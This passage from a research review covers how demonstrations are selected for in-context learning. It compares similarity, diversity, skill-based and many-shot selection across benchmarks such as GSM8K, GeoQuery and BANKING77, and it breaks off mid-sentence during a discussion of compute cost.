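On GSM8K, having demonstrations mattered far more than which rule selected them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.45 with no demonstrations and between 81.7 and 82.3 with four demonstrations selected by any of the four rules. The rules' scores were also within 1 point of one another for Gemma-2-9B and within 1.3 for Mistral-7B. On GSM-Plus-Mini, the diverse subset rule scored 1.6 points higher than nearest neighbours with Llama, but 1.2 points lower with Gemma and 0.7 lower with Mistral.

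Xiao and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the query and takes one example from each cluster of the pool, like the diversity rule that Margatina and colleagues tested. With four demonstrations on GSM8K, it beat nearest neighbours by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.0 for Gemma but did 5.4 points worse for Mistral. Every query gets the same four examples under this rule, so the results depend heavily on whether those four suit the model.

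Results on GSM8K were no clearer for two commercial-grade models. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0 with random demonstrations, 91.1 with nearest neighbours and 92.8 with the diverse subset, while DeepSeek-V3 scored between 95.4 and 96.2 with every selection rule. The gap was wider on PRM800K, a set of 500 harder problems, where GPT-4o-mini scored 66.6 with nearest neighbours and 71.2 with the diverse subset, each with a sampling error of about 2 points.

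### Demonstrations from another dataset

Nearest-neighbour selection could do worse when the demonstration pool comes from a different source than the queries, since even the closest examples may then be misleading. To test this, Xiao and colleagues used demonstrations from other datasets. For PRM800K problems, the table gives the average of eight results from two Llama and two Gemma models, each tested with four and eight demonstrations. The averages Xiao and colleagues print are a third higher because they divide the sum of the eight results by six.

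| Source of demonstrations | Random | Nearest | Diverse subset | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 46.4 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| GSM8K (easier problems) | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 47.3 |

Nearest neighbours beat the diverse subset by 2.1 points when the demonstrations came from the same dataset as the queries, but trailed it by 0.9 points when the demonstrations came from GSM8K. Nearest neighbours therefore lost their advantage with GSM8K demonstrations, but there is only weak evidence that diversity is better in that case. The mixed rule did no better than nearest neighbours in either case.

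Sentiment classification gave a similar result. On SST-2 queries, nearest neighbours beat the mixed rule by 1.5 points for Llama when the demonstrations also came from SST-2. With Amazon product reviews as demonstrations, the mixed rule scored 89.6 and nearest neighbours 89.5, a difference of one review out of the 1,000 tested.

The gain was much larger when queries came from the same subject but combined its parts in new ways. CodeLlama-34B, a version of Llama for code, gained 8.9 points from the mixed rule on ordinary GeoQuery questions. It gained 13.2 on questions whose program templates weren't in the pool (from 43.5 to 56.7) and 14.3 on questions that needed longer programs (from 30.2 to 44.6). This agrees with Levy and colleagues' finding on coverage. Diversity seems to become much more useful when queries combine familiar parts in new ways, but only slightly more useful when the subject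 or difficulty changes.

### Why diversity might help beyond coverage

Xiao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each question is a list of skills, each skill has a fixed but unknown value, and the correct answer is the sum of those values. Two demonstrations usually fit many different sets of values. They assume the language model picks the fitting set with the smallest sum of squares, which is roughly what earlier research found that transformers trained on this kind of problem do.

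In their first theorem, every available demonstration contains at most half of the skills in the query. Many demonstrations tie for nearest, so nearest-neighbour selection may take two that contain the same half. The mixed rule takes two that contain different halves, and its expected error is lower for any α between 0 and 1. Coverage has the same advantage in the Texas example.

The second theorem concerns irrelevant skills. Suppose a query needs skills A and B, and every skill is worth 1, so the correct answer is 2. One pair of demonstrations contains A with C and B with C, where C is irrelevant to the query. Each demonstration adds up to 2, and the smallest values that fit are 2/3 for A and B and 4/3 for C. The model therefore predicts 4/3 for the query, because some of the value of A and B is assigned to C. If the second demonstration contains B with D instead, the smallest values are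 1 for every skill, and the prediction is correct. Both pairs cover the query equally well, but the demonstrations in the second pair don't share an irrelevant skill.

This could explain why similar demonstrations mislead a model when they share a feature irrelevant to the answer, as passages in SQuAD might. However, the theorem requires α to be at least 1 − 1/l, where l is the number of skills in the query. Since l is at least 3, α must be at least 0.67, but the main experiments used 0.5. In both theorems, the mixed rule also chooses among demonstrations that are about equally similar to the query, so the theory supports using diversity to break ties, not to replace similarity.

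### Similarity measured part by part

Methods that select for coverage and diversity still choose sets of demonstrations that are nearly as similar to the query as the nearest neighbours are. On SMCalFlow-CS with eight combined examples in the pool, the average cosine similarity to the query was 0.50 for nearest neighbours and 0.47 for the coverage method of Levy and colleagues, but the coverage method was 19 points more accurate. Example D in the Texas question is also useful because it closely resembles one part of the query.

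Giving up too much similarity also lowered scores on GeoQuery. Random demonstrations, which are varied too, did worst. The diverse subset rule scored 33.79, 29 points below ordinary nearest neighbours. It picked the nearest examples from a subset of only 100 of the 600 in the pool, so the best matches were often missing. Xiao and colleagues didn't test a random subset of 100, which would show how much of the loss came from the smaller pool and how much from filling it with unusual examples. They cite *How Do In-Context Examples Affect Compositional Generalization?*, a 2023 paper by Shengnan An and others, for the risk that diverse selection brings in examples too unlike the query.

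On COVR-10, unusually, random demonstrations beat nearest neighbours by 7.6 points. Its vocabulary is so small that 24 random examples probably contain most of what is needed to answer a query. Even so, choosing demonstrations to cover the query's words beat random selection by 8.7 points.

The clearest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues' test of measuring similarity on the correct answers instead of the questions. For GeoQuery, they represented each answer by which of 52 words it contained, such as table names and SQL commands. This can't work in practice, because the query's answer isn't known in advance, but it shows what a better measure of similarity could achieve. With Gemma-2-9B and four demonstrations, it raised the accuracy of nearest neighbours from 61.14 to 79.64, about twice the gain from using the mixed rule with the ordinary encoder. Combining the mixed rule with the better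 measure raised accuracy further, to 84.29. Much of the gain from diversity on GeoQuery therefore seems to come from compensating for an encoder that misses relevant features, though redundancy among demonstrations still lowers accuracy by a few points when those features are captured.

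## Do similar demonstrations help with multi-step reasoning?

On GeoQuery, Xiao and colleagues found that nearest neighbours were much more useful when they compared answers instead of questions. This choice may matter even more in problems that take several steps. The method is usually what carries over from one such problem to another, and two questions with the same story can need different methods, as these invented examples show.

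| Problem | Solution |
|---|---|
| **Query.** A train leaves a station at 60 km/h. Two hours later, a second train follows it at 90 km/h. How long does the second train take to catch up? | Head start ÷ difference in speeds: 120 / 30 = 4 hours |
| **Same story.** Two trains leave stations 300 km apart and travel towards each other at 60 and 90 km/h. How long until they meet? | Distance ÷ sum of speeds: 300 / 150 = 2 hours |
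| **Same method.** Ben has $150 and saves $20 a week. Ana has nothing and saves $45 a week. How long until she has as much as Ben? | Head start ÷ difference in rates: 150 / 25 = 6 weeks |

Most encoders would probably rank the other train problem as the closer match. A model that followed its method would add the speeds and get 120 / 150 = 0.8 hours. The savings problem has the right method, but a search for similar questions is unlikely to find it. Demonstrations for such tasks usually include a chain of thought, the written steps that lead to the answer, so a mismatched demonstration can suggest a whole wrong procedure.

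### Same wording, different method

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve PhD students rewrite 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. The students made small changes to the wording of each problem to produce a simple version, which the original method still solves, and a hard version, which it doesn't. For example, in one original problem, three people are picked at random from ten at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats (1/12). In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third (1/36).

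The simple and hard versions both stay so close to the original problem that an embedding search nearly always ranks it first among all 279 originals. Huang and colleagues gave models the original problem and its solution as the only demonstration. Nearly all the models improved on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the demonstration corrected 24 to 40% of the errors that large closed models had made without it, but it also caused new errors, equal in number to about 18 to 40% of the errors made without it. The overall improvement was below 5% for most models.

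This is one of the better tests of the causal claim because it keeps similarity nearly constant and varies whether the demonstration's method also works for the query. Similar demonstrations helped little when the query needed a different method. However, the hard versions are harder even without a demonstration. In that condition, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model (trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers), solved 95.0% of the simple versions and 78.5% of the hard ones.

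### Similar questions with worked solutions

Chung and colleagues tested ordinary nearest-neighbour selection on reasoning tasks. They ranked the training questions by similarity to the query, ignoring the solutions. For each query, they built one prompt from the most similar questions and another from the least similar, with up to 128 demonstrations. Each reasoning question kept its worked solution from the dataset. A third prompt used demonstrations not chosen by similarity. They averaged the results over Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and two Qwen3 models. Only the Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

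On BANKING77, a dataset of banking requests, the most similar demonstrations consistently beat the least similar ones. On geometry and number theory problems from MATH, and on DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels, the most similar demonstrations did worse than both other sets. The selection gain from similarity was negative on these three tasks. The result held separately for the reasoning models and the other models. Chung and colleagues published it in graphs without exact values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

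Their explanation is that similar questions can have incompatible solution methods. In one example, the query is about a right-angled triangle with sides of 60 and 80, and the solution uses its area and Pythagoras's theorem. The similar demonstration also shows right-angled triangles, but each has a 60° angle, so the demonstrated solution halves a length twice. The example is convincing, but they did not count how often such mismatches caused errors.

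Redundancy could also explain part of the result, since the 128 nearest geometry questions probably repeat a few kinds of problem. The least similar demonstrations were still geometry problems but may have covered more methods. Nearest neighbours do not always do worse in mathematics, since they beat random demonstrations on PRM800K in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

### The number and order of worked solutions

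Reasoning models also responded differently from other models when Chung and colleagues added more demonstrations with worked solutions. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved, while other models, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, became unstable and often got worse. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B scored 66.2% on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 73.1% with 128, and its chains of thought became 24% shorter. It scored 65.8% with 128 demonstrations when reasoning mode was off.

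The improvement was uneven. Qwen3-14B scored no better on geometry with 64 demonstrations than with 16, and its DetectiveQA score fell from 76.0% with 16 demonstrations to 72.7% with 128. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 stayed at about 76% on geometry. Chung and colleagues report no zero-shot scores for these tests, so the figures measure only the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt that already had some.

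They also put the same demonstrations in five random orders. As they added demonstrations, order mattered less on classification tasks but more on reasoning tasks. A repeat with new demonstrations only partly supported this. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation across orders grew from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. For Qwen3-14B on number theory, it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128.

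To find a good order, they embedded each complete demonstration, including its solution, and treated the sequence as a path through embedding space. If v is the step from one demonstration to the next and w is the step after that, the path turns by

θ = arccos( (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖) )

Three demonstrations at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on a straight line, so the turn is 0°. If the third is at (1, 1) instead, the turn is 90°. Among random orders of 128 demonstrations, those with smaller turns tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.55 between turning and accuracy. An ordering method called Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS) looks for a short path with small turns. Despite the word "Selection" in its name, CDS changes only the order of the demonstrations. The table shows accuracy with 64 demonstrations.

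| Task | Model | Original order | CDS | CDS with a second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | 75.37 | 80.79 | 76.83 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 65.14 | 68.89 | 70.36 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | 88.56 | 92.04 | 88.70 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.30 | 87.78 | 87.22 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | 83.77 | 85.06 | 86.36 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 70.78 | 73.38 | 75.32 |

CDS doesn't use the query, so resemblance to the query can't explain its gains. With the first encoder, it raised scores by an average of 1.6 points across all 24 combinations of task, model and number of demonstrations, though it lowered them in five. The largest gain, for gpt-5.2 on geometry, was 5.42 points with the first encoder but only 1.46 with the second. CDS did best with 64 demonstrations.

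As a control, Chung and colleagues built an order that kept neighbouring demonstrations close together but forced sharp turns. It scored 0.2 to 7.7 points below the smooth order in all 16 comparisons. On number theory, however, the smooth order in this test was no better on average than the original order, so the gap there came from sharp turns lowering scores.

### Whether the models learn a method from the prompt

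Chung and colleagues interpret these results as learning at test time, in which the model learns a procedure from the worked solutions instead of matching the query to a similar example. They measured accuracy under different selections and orders of demonstrations, and other explanations could also fit those results.

Their most direct test kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B. They conclude that the models use the procedures in the individual worked solutions.

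Much of the improvement did not depend on those procedures. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B gained 9.4 points with the proper solutions and 8.1 points with the repeated one, so it kept 87% of the improvement. Qwen3-14B kept about half. The losses of 1.3 and 2.5 points at 128 demonstrations are also close to the sampling error of about 2 points on each score. The models, especially the larger one, plausibly made some use of the procedures, but most of the smaller model's improvement must have come from something else in the prompt.

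Who wrote the solutions also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% on geometry with 16 of the dataset's solutions and 35.6% with 16 it had written itself, even though all of its own had wrong final answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. The similarity that helped here was between the demonstrations and the model's own writing, not between the demonstrations and the query.

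### Matching on skills or reasoning

If questions with similar wording often need different methods, it could help to select demonstrations by the method they need instead of their wording. In *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, An, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite each question as a description of the skills it needs, guided by 16 handwritten descriptions. A question about how many different colleges a football team's players came from becomes a description of joining two tables and counting the distinct values in a column. Their method, Skill-KNN, then selects the demonstrations whose descriptions are most similar to the query's. The table shows accuracy with four demonstrations and the same encoder throughout.

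| Task | Model | Random | Nearest questions | Nearest skill descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (writing SQL) | GPT-4 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| Spider (writing SQL) | text-chat-davinci-002 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 76.8 |
| COGS (sentences to logical forms) | text-chat-davinci-002 | 59.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | text-chat-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 71.0 |

On Spider, choosing demonstrations with similar questions gained almost nothing over random selection, whereas choosing ones that required similar skills gained 4 to 5 points. Spider's test questions concern databases that never appear in the pool, and the prompt lists their tables and columns, so the model doesn't need demonstrations to supply those names. The contrast with GeoQuery supports the suspicion that much of the 50-point gain there came from demonstrations supplying the right names. On GSM8K, matching by skill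 beat matching by question by only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection*, compared training examples with the model's own reasoning about the query. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the query step by step without demonstrations.
2. An encoder finds the four training examples most similar to that reasoning.
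3. The model answers again with these demonstrations and gives its reasons.
4. The new reasoning replaces the old, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model has given three answers.
5. The most common answer wins.

They tested the method on GPT-3.5 and used voting over three answers for the other selection methods too. The last column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between queries and their demonstrations.

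| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonsenseQA | Average of six datasets | Similarity to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.6 | 35.4 | 77.0 | 67.9 | 0.32 |
| Nearest questions | 76.1 | 35.6 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 0.68 |
| Nearest skill descriptions | 76.5 | 35.1 | 75.2 | 67.7 | not reported |
| Nearest to the model's reasoning | 78.5 | 37.5 | 78.1 | 69.8 | 0.48 |

The best method chose demonstrations that were less similar to the query than the nearest questions. Choosing the nearest questions instead of random ones more than doubled the similarity, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. Qin and colleagues describe one query about what is hardest to dust in a home. The four nearest questions were also about dust, and GPT-3.5 chose "most buildings", which was the answer to the last of them and also one of the query's options.

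Matching on reasoning adds only 2 to 3 points, and it depends on the model's first attempt. If that attempt takes the wrong approach, the search will look for demonstrations of the same wrong approach. Matching on skill descriptions has a similar weakness, because a model must first work out which skills the query needs. Demonstrations chosen this way did slightly worse than random ones on MATH, the hardest of the mathematics tests.

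### A condition for a demonstration to help

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to derive when a demonstration helps. They simplified attention by removing its exponential weights, so that a demonstration acts like one extra training example for a linear model. In simplified notation, one demonstration lowers the error on the query if

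r × g > D × (S + c)

- g is the size of the gradient of the model's error on the query. It is usually close to zero when the model already answers well.
- D is the distance between the query and the demonstration in the model's own internal representation.
- S is small when the model already solves the demonstration reliably, which they call inference stability.
- r (at most 1) and c depend on the model, and c also depends on the query.

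Suppose r is 0.5 and S + c is 2. The condition then holds for any demonstration with D below 1 if g is 4, but only for those with D below 0.25 if g is 1. The better a model already handles a query, the closer a demonstration must be for the theorem to guarantee that it helps. Similarity matters in this theory, but it depends on how the model represents the problems, and even a close demonstration may not help a strong model.

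The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a demonstration to help, but a demonstration that fails the condition may still be useful. For several demonstrations, it adds up their individual effects, so it does not account for order or redundancy, which mattered in the experiments of Chung and colleagues and of Levy and colleagues.

The selection method based on this theory, LMS3, favours demonstrations with a low product of D and S, but rejects any whose distance is not among the smallest few percent in the pool. If none remain, the model answers without demonstrations. The table compares accuracy with at most one demonstration. "Nearest" uses an OpenAI encoder, and LMS3 used Llama 3 8B to choose demonstrations for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

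| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Random | Nearest | LMS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 41.4 | 40.5 | 41.6 | 44.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 82.0 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 80.0 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 86.2 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 96.1 |
| MATH | Llama 2 13B | 9.6 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 32.4 | 33.0 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| MATH | ChatGPT | 48.2 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
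| MATH | GPT-4 | 75.8 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 75.2 |

Choosing the nearest question instead of a random one changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points. For GPT-4 on MATH, every selection method scored below zero-shot. Using the nearest question lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, while LMS3 lowered it by 0.6, perhaps because its rejection rule could leave a query without a demonstration. Without that rule, LMS3 sometimes scored below zero-shot with the Llama models too. Liu, Huang and colleagues also tested Qin and colleagues' method with one demonstration. With that method, Llama 3 8B scored 80.8% on GSM8K, below its zero-shot score.

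### Whether strong models gain anything

Similarity can explain a gain only if demonstrations produce one, and in mathematics, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that much of the apparent gain came from how answers were scored. A common scoring script for GSM8K takes the last number in the output as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put the answer inside a formatted box and then keep writing. When the researchers corrected the script, models scored higher without demonstrations than with them.

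They then tested seven methods of choosing eight demonstrations, including nearest neighbours and random selection, on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and other models. In most cases, demonstrations matched zero-shot prompting or did worse. Older models such as Llama 2 7B, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B, still clearly benefited from demonstrations. Using higher-quality worked solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, raised the scores of Qwen2.5 models a little, but seldom above their zero-shot scores.

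Xiao and colleagues reported a gain of more than 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. When Cheng and colleagues tested the model on the 1,319 problems, it made 183 errors without demonstrations (86% accuracy) and 182 with eight. The prompts differed, and the versions of the model may have too, but most of the earlier gain probably had little to do with reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly ignore the demonstrations, because Qwen2.5-72B did about as well when half the words in them were replaced with "XXX". But Llama got only 91 problems wrong both with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations changed the outcome on another 183, correcting 92 answers and making 91 wrong. The total gain can therefore be near zero even when demonstrations change many outcomes, as on the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb*.

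Reasoning models can lose much more accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The demonstrations were the questions nearest to the query from a pool of 114,000, with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one demonstration lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8.

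In one error, the query and the demonstration both used the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration's goal was to make two numbers as close as possible, and it split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The query asked for a number divisible by 22, but the model copied the equal sums and overlooked what divisibility requires. This is the same kind of mistake as adding the speeds in the train problem. But Wang and colleagues did not test random demonstrations, so they can't tell how much of the loss came from similarity and how much from simply having long solutions in the prompt.

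Models could still use these demonstrations indirectly. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the two problems, write down which strategies might transfer, and then solve the query without seeing the demonstration's solution. GPT-4.1 rose from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME and o1-mini gained 2.7 points. Part of the gain may come from the extra steps giving the model more time to reason, but the method also beat others that use extra computation.

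These losses seem to contradict Chung and colleagues, who found that Qwen3 models improved with more demonstrations, but both results could be right. Wang and colleagues compared zero demonstrations with one to three, while the Qwen3 scores above are for 16 to 128. Accuracy might drop at first and recover later, or long solutions written by another model might do more harm than the shorter ones in MATH. A zero-shot score in the many-shot experiment would help settle this.

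Developers' advice is more cautious about demonstrations than the experimental results are. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek evaluated R1 without demonstrations because demonstrations might lower its performance. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its older o-series models, recommends prompting reasoning models differently from other models. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI suggests starting without examples and adding them as needed. But OpenAI's general prompting advice also suggests this, so the recommendation is weak evidence that demonstrations harm reasoning models in particular.

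None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. The newest model in them, gpt-5.2, appears only in the ordering experiment, so these studies don't measure whether demonstrations, similar or not, help today's best reasoning models.

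## Does selection still matter with hundreds of demonstrations?

Most of the experiments above used fewer than 20 demonstrations per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, accepts up to 2 million tokens, which is enough for thousands of short demonstrations. A random set of that size will often include demonstrations that closely resemble the query, so choosing the most similar ones should help less.

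### The chance of drawing a close example

Suppose a pool has N examples and m of them are close to the query. If we draw k different examples at random, the chance that at least one of them is close is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)^m

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The approximation is easier to follow. Each close example has a chance of k/N of being in the draw, so the chance of missing all m of them is about (1 − k/N) multiplied by itself m times.

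Bertsch and colleagues compared BM25 with random selection on five classification datasets, mainly using versions of Llama 2 7B. Retrieval helped most on BANKING77, which has 10,003 training examples and 77 labels, or about 130 examples per label. The table applies the formula to this pool, first for the 10 examples closest to the query (m = 10) and then for all the examples with the query's label (m = 130). The last column shows by how many percentage points BM25 beat random selection.

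| Demonstrations | Random set has one of the 10 closest | Random set has the right label | BM25's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 51.5 |
| 100 | 9.6% | 73% | 36.0 |
| 838 | 58% | over 99.9% | 11.9 |
| 1,500 | 80% | over 99.9% | 4.9 |

The lead shrinks as the formula predicts, although the rows come from versions of Llama 2 with different context windows. With 100 random demonstrations, about a quarter of the prompts lack the right label, which may explain part of the 36-point lead. With 838, nearly every prompt has it, so missing labels can't explain the remaining 11.9 points. Those points could come from a closer example or from more copies of the right label. Bertsch and colleagues compared each query with both the text and the label of each demonstration, so a query about a stolen card would match every demonstration labelled "lost or stolen card".

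In the longest prompts, using the same random set for every query scored at most 5 points lower than selecting demonstrations with BM25 on each of the five datasets. The gap shrank partly because Bertsch and colleagues filled the rest of the BM25 prompt with random examples once no more pool examples shared a meaningful word with the query. On SAMSum, where the model summarizes chat conversations, BM25's best score was 0.1 to 0.5 points below random selection's for four of the five models.

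Similarity can still matter when retrieved demonstrations do only slightly better than random ones. On BANKING77, the original Llama 2 scored 92.4% with 100 retrieved demonstrations, while the version with the longest context window scored 88.0% with 1,750 random ones. If the model finds the relevant demonstrations in a long prompt by itself, as the restricted-attention experiment suggests, selecting them beforehand could stop improving accuracy even though the model still relies on similar demonstrations for its answers.

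### Few significant gains in 54 comparisons

In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that careful selection rarely helps in long prompts. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets, giving 54 comparisons per selection method. Each prompt contained 64 demonstrations. The similarity method selected the query's nearest neighbours, and the diversity method took one example from each of 64 clusters. The table shows how often each method was significantly better than random selection.

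| Task | Runs per method | Comparisons | Similarity better | Diversity better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarization | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Classification | 10 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | 54 | 5 | 7 |

Half of the comparisons used only three runs per method. In a standard t-test, averages of three runs must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to count as significantly different, while averages of ten runs must differ by only about 0.9. The lack of a significant difference in translation or summarization is therefore weak evidence that the methods are equally good. Four of the five significant gains from similarity came from the comparisons with ten runs. Chance alone would produce one or two such gains in 54 comparisons, so five is only slight evidence that similarity helped.

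These tests can still rule out large gains. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and random demonstrations, the standard deviation of translation scores between runs was at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of about 0.023 would have been statistically significant even with three runs.

Baek and colleagues also tested the method of Qin and colleagues, which selects demonstrations similar to the model's own reasoning. The method had added 2 to 3 points with four demonstrations, but in long prompts it scored within 0.004 of random selection on all four types of task. Adding data helped more than improving selection. On 15 datasets, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 0.574 with random demonstrations, 0.586 with the best selection method for each dataset, and 0.601 when the researchers added demonstrations that the model had written.

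To explain why selection mattered so little, they measured how much of the data a prompt covers. They took the convex hull of the demonstrations' embeddings, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, and compared its volume with that of the whole dataset's hull. With 64 demonstrations, the prompt's hull already had more than 80% of the dataset hull's volume in almost all tasks.

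This measure shows how far the demonstrations spread, not how close any of them is to a query. Four points at the corners of a square cover its area, but a query in the middle is far from all of them. The result is therefore a better explanation for why choosing diverse demonstrations adds little than for why choosing similar ones adds little.

### Evidence that the lead can last

In *Refract ICL*, Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with one of the same models, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared random selection with selection by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words. The table shows TF-IDF's lead on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The first, scored by BLEU, is translating software documentation from English into Japanese while keeping its formatting tags. In COUNTFACT, the model decides whether a sentence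 describes something that didn't happen. In ATIS, it marks details such as cities and dates in requests about flights.

| Demonstrations | Documentation | COUNTFACT | ATIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On COUNTFACT and ATIS, the lead shrank to 0.02 and 0.04, which is 5 to 6% of the total gain over zero-shot. Such small leads are uncertain without a measure of the spread between runs. On documentation, the lead barely changed, and with 100 demonstrations it still made up 32% of the total gain. Akula and colleagues also increased the number of demonstrations to 2,000 on ATIS and on finding chemicals and diseases in medical text. Retrieved demonstrations that balanced the classes still beat random ones.

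More elaborate retrieval wasn't always better. With 100 demonstrations, a retriever trained on many tasks beat TF-IDF by 0.04 on documentation but scored 0.06 below random selection on COUNTFACT.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) studied how well models detect illicit promotion online. It also found that, with a Mistral model, selecting demonstrations by word overlap or by embeddings beat random selection by a substantial margin, even at the larger numbers of demonstrations tested.

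### Differences in tasks and pools

Baek and colleagues suggest that retrieval looked useful in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments because the models had relatively short context windows. A short window can't explain the documentation result, since Akula and colleagues used a model with a 2-million-token window. The number of demonstrations can't explain it either, because Akula and colleagues still found a lead of 0.12 with 100 demonstrations, more than the 64 that Baek and colleagues used. The small number of runs also can't explain it, since three would have been enough to detect a gain that large.

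The type of text is a more likely reason. Baek and colleagues took their translation data from FLORES-200, a collection of general sentences on many subjects. Software documentation repeats phrases, product terms and tags, so a close match can supply wording for the model to reuse. Agrawal and colleagues similarly found that one retrieved example helped greatly with legal texts but not with translations of the Koran.

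Small pools may also have hidden the benefit of similarity. FLORES-200 has about 1,000 sentences in each of its public splits. With a pool of that size, 64 random demonstrations have a 48% chance of including at least one of the 10 sentences closest to the query, compared with 6% for a pool of 10,000. The four reasoning tasks come from BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks have 250 examples in total, so 64 demonstrations make up at least a quarter of the pool. A small pool is also less likely to contain anything very close to the query, so even the nearest demonstrations may not help much.

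Lu and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how pool size affects such comparisons. Their translation pool had only 1,012 sentences. The table gives the average number of demonstrations that a random set of k would share with the k nearest ones (k²/N, where N is the pool size), followed by BM25's average lead.

| Demonstrations (k) | Shared with the k nearest | BM25's lead (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
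| 5 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 62 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 988 | 0.1 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, the random and retrieved prompts are almost identical, so retrieval's 0.1-point lead doesn't show whether selection would matter with a larger pool. Between 5 and 50 demonstrations, the lead didn't shrink, and in Oro it grew from 5.3 to 7.2 points. One close example is probably not enough here, because each similar sentence can supply different words in the target language.

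Retrieval also reduced the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given score. With 50 retrieved sentences, the average score was 40.3, about the same as with 250 random ones (40.2). With 250 retrieved sentences, it was 41.2, half a point below the score with 1,000 random ones.

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) divides tasks into those a model can do well with only the most similar examples and those that require understanding all the examples. Many of the 12 models tested did well with up to 64,000 tokens on the first type but lost accuracy with only 16,000 on the second. This distinction fits the evidence better than a single number of demonstrations beyond which selection stops mattering. It also allows for tasks where similarity hurts, such as the mathematics problems on which Chung and colleagues found that many similar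 worked solutions did worse than dissimilar ones.

### The cost of choosing anew for each query

Even when similar demonstrations are better, using different ones for each query takes a lot of computation when prompts are long. A transformer computes keys and values for each demonstration that depend only on that demonstration and the text before it. If every prompt starts with the same demonstrations, the model can compute these vectors once and store them for later queries, but it has to compute them again if the demonstrations change.

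Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, estimate the cost of attention by counting how many pairs of tokens the model compares. Suppose the stored demonstrations contain c tokens, the newly chosen ones s and the query t. The cost per query is then proportional to

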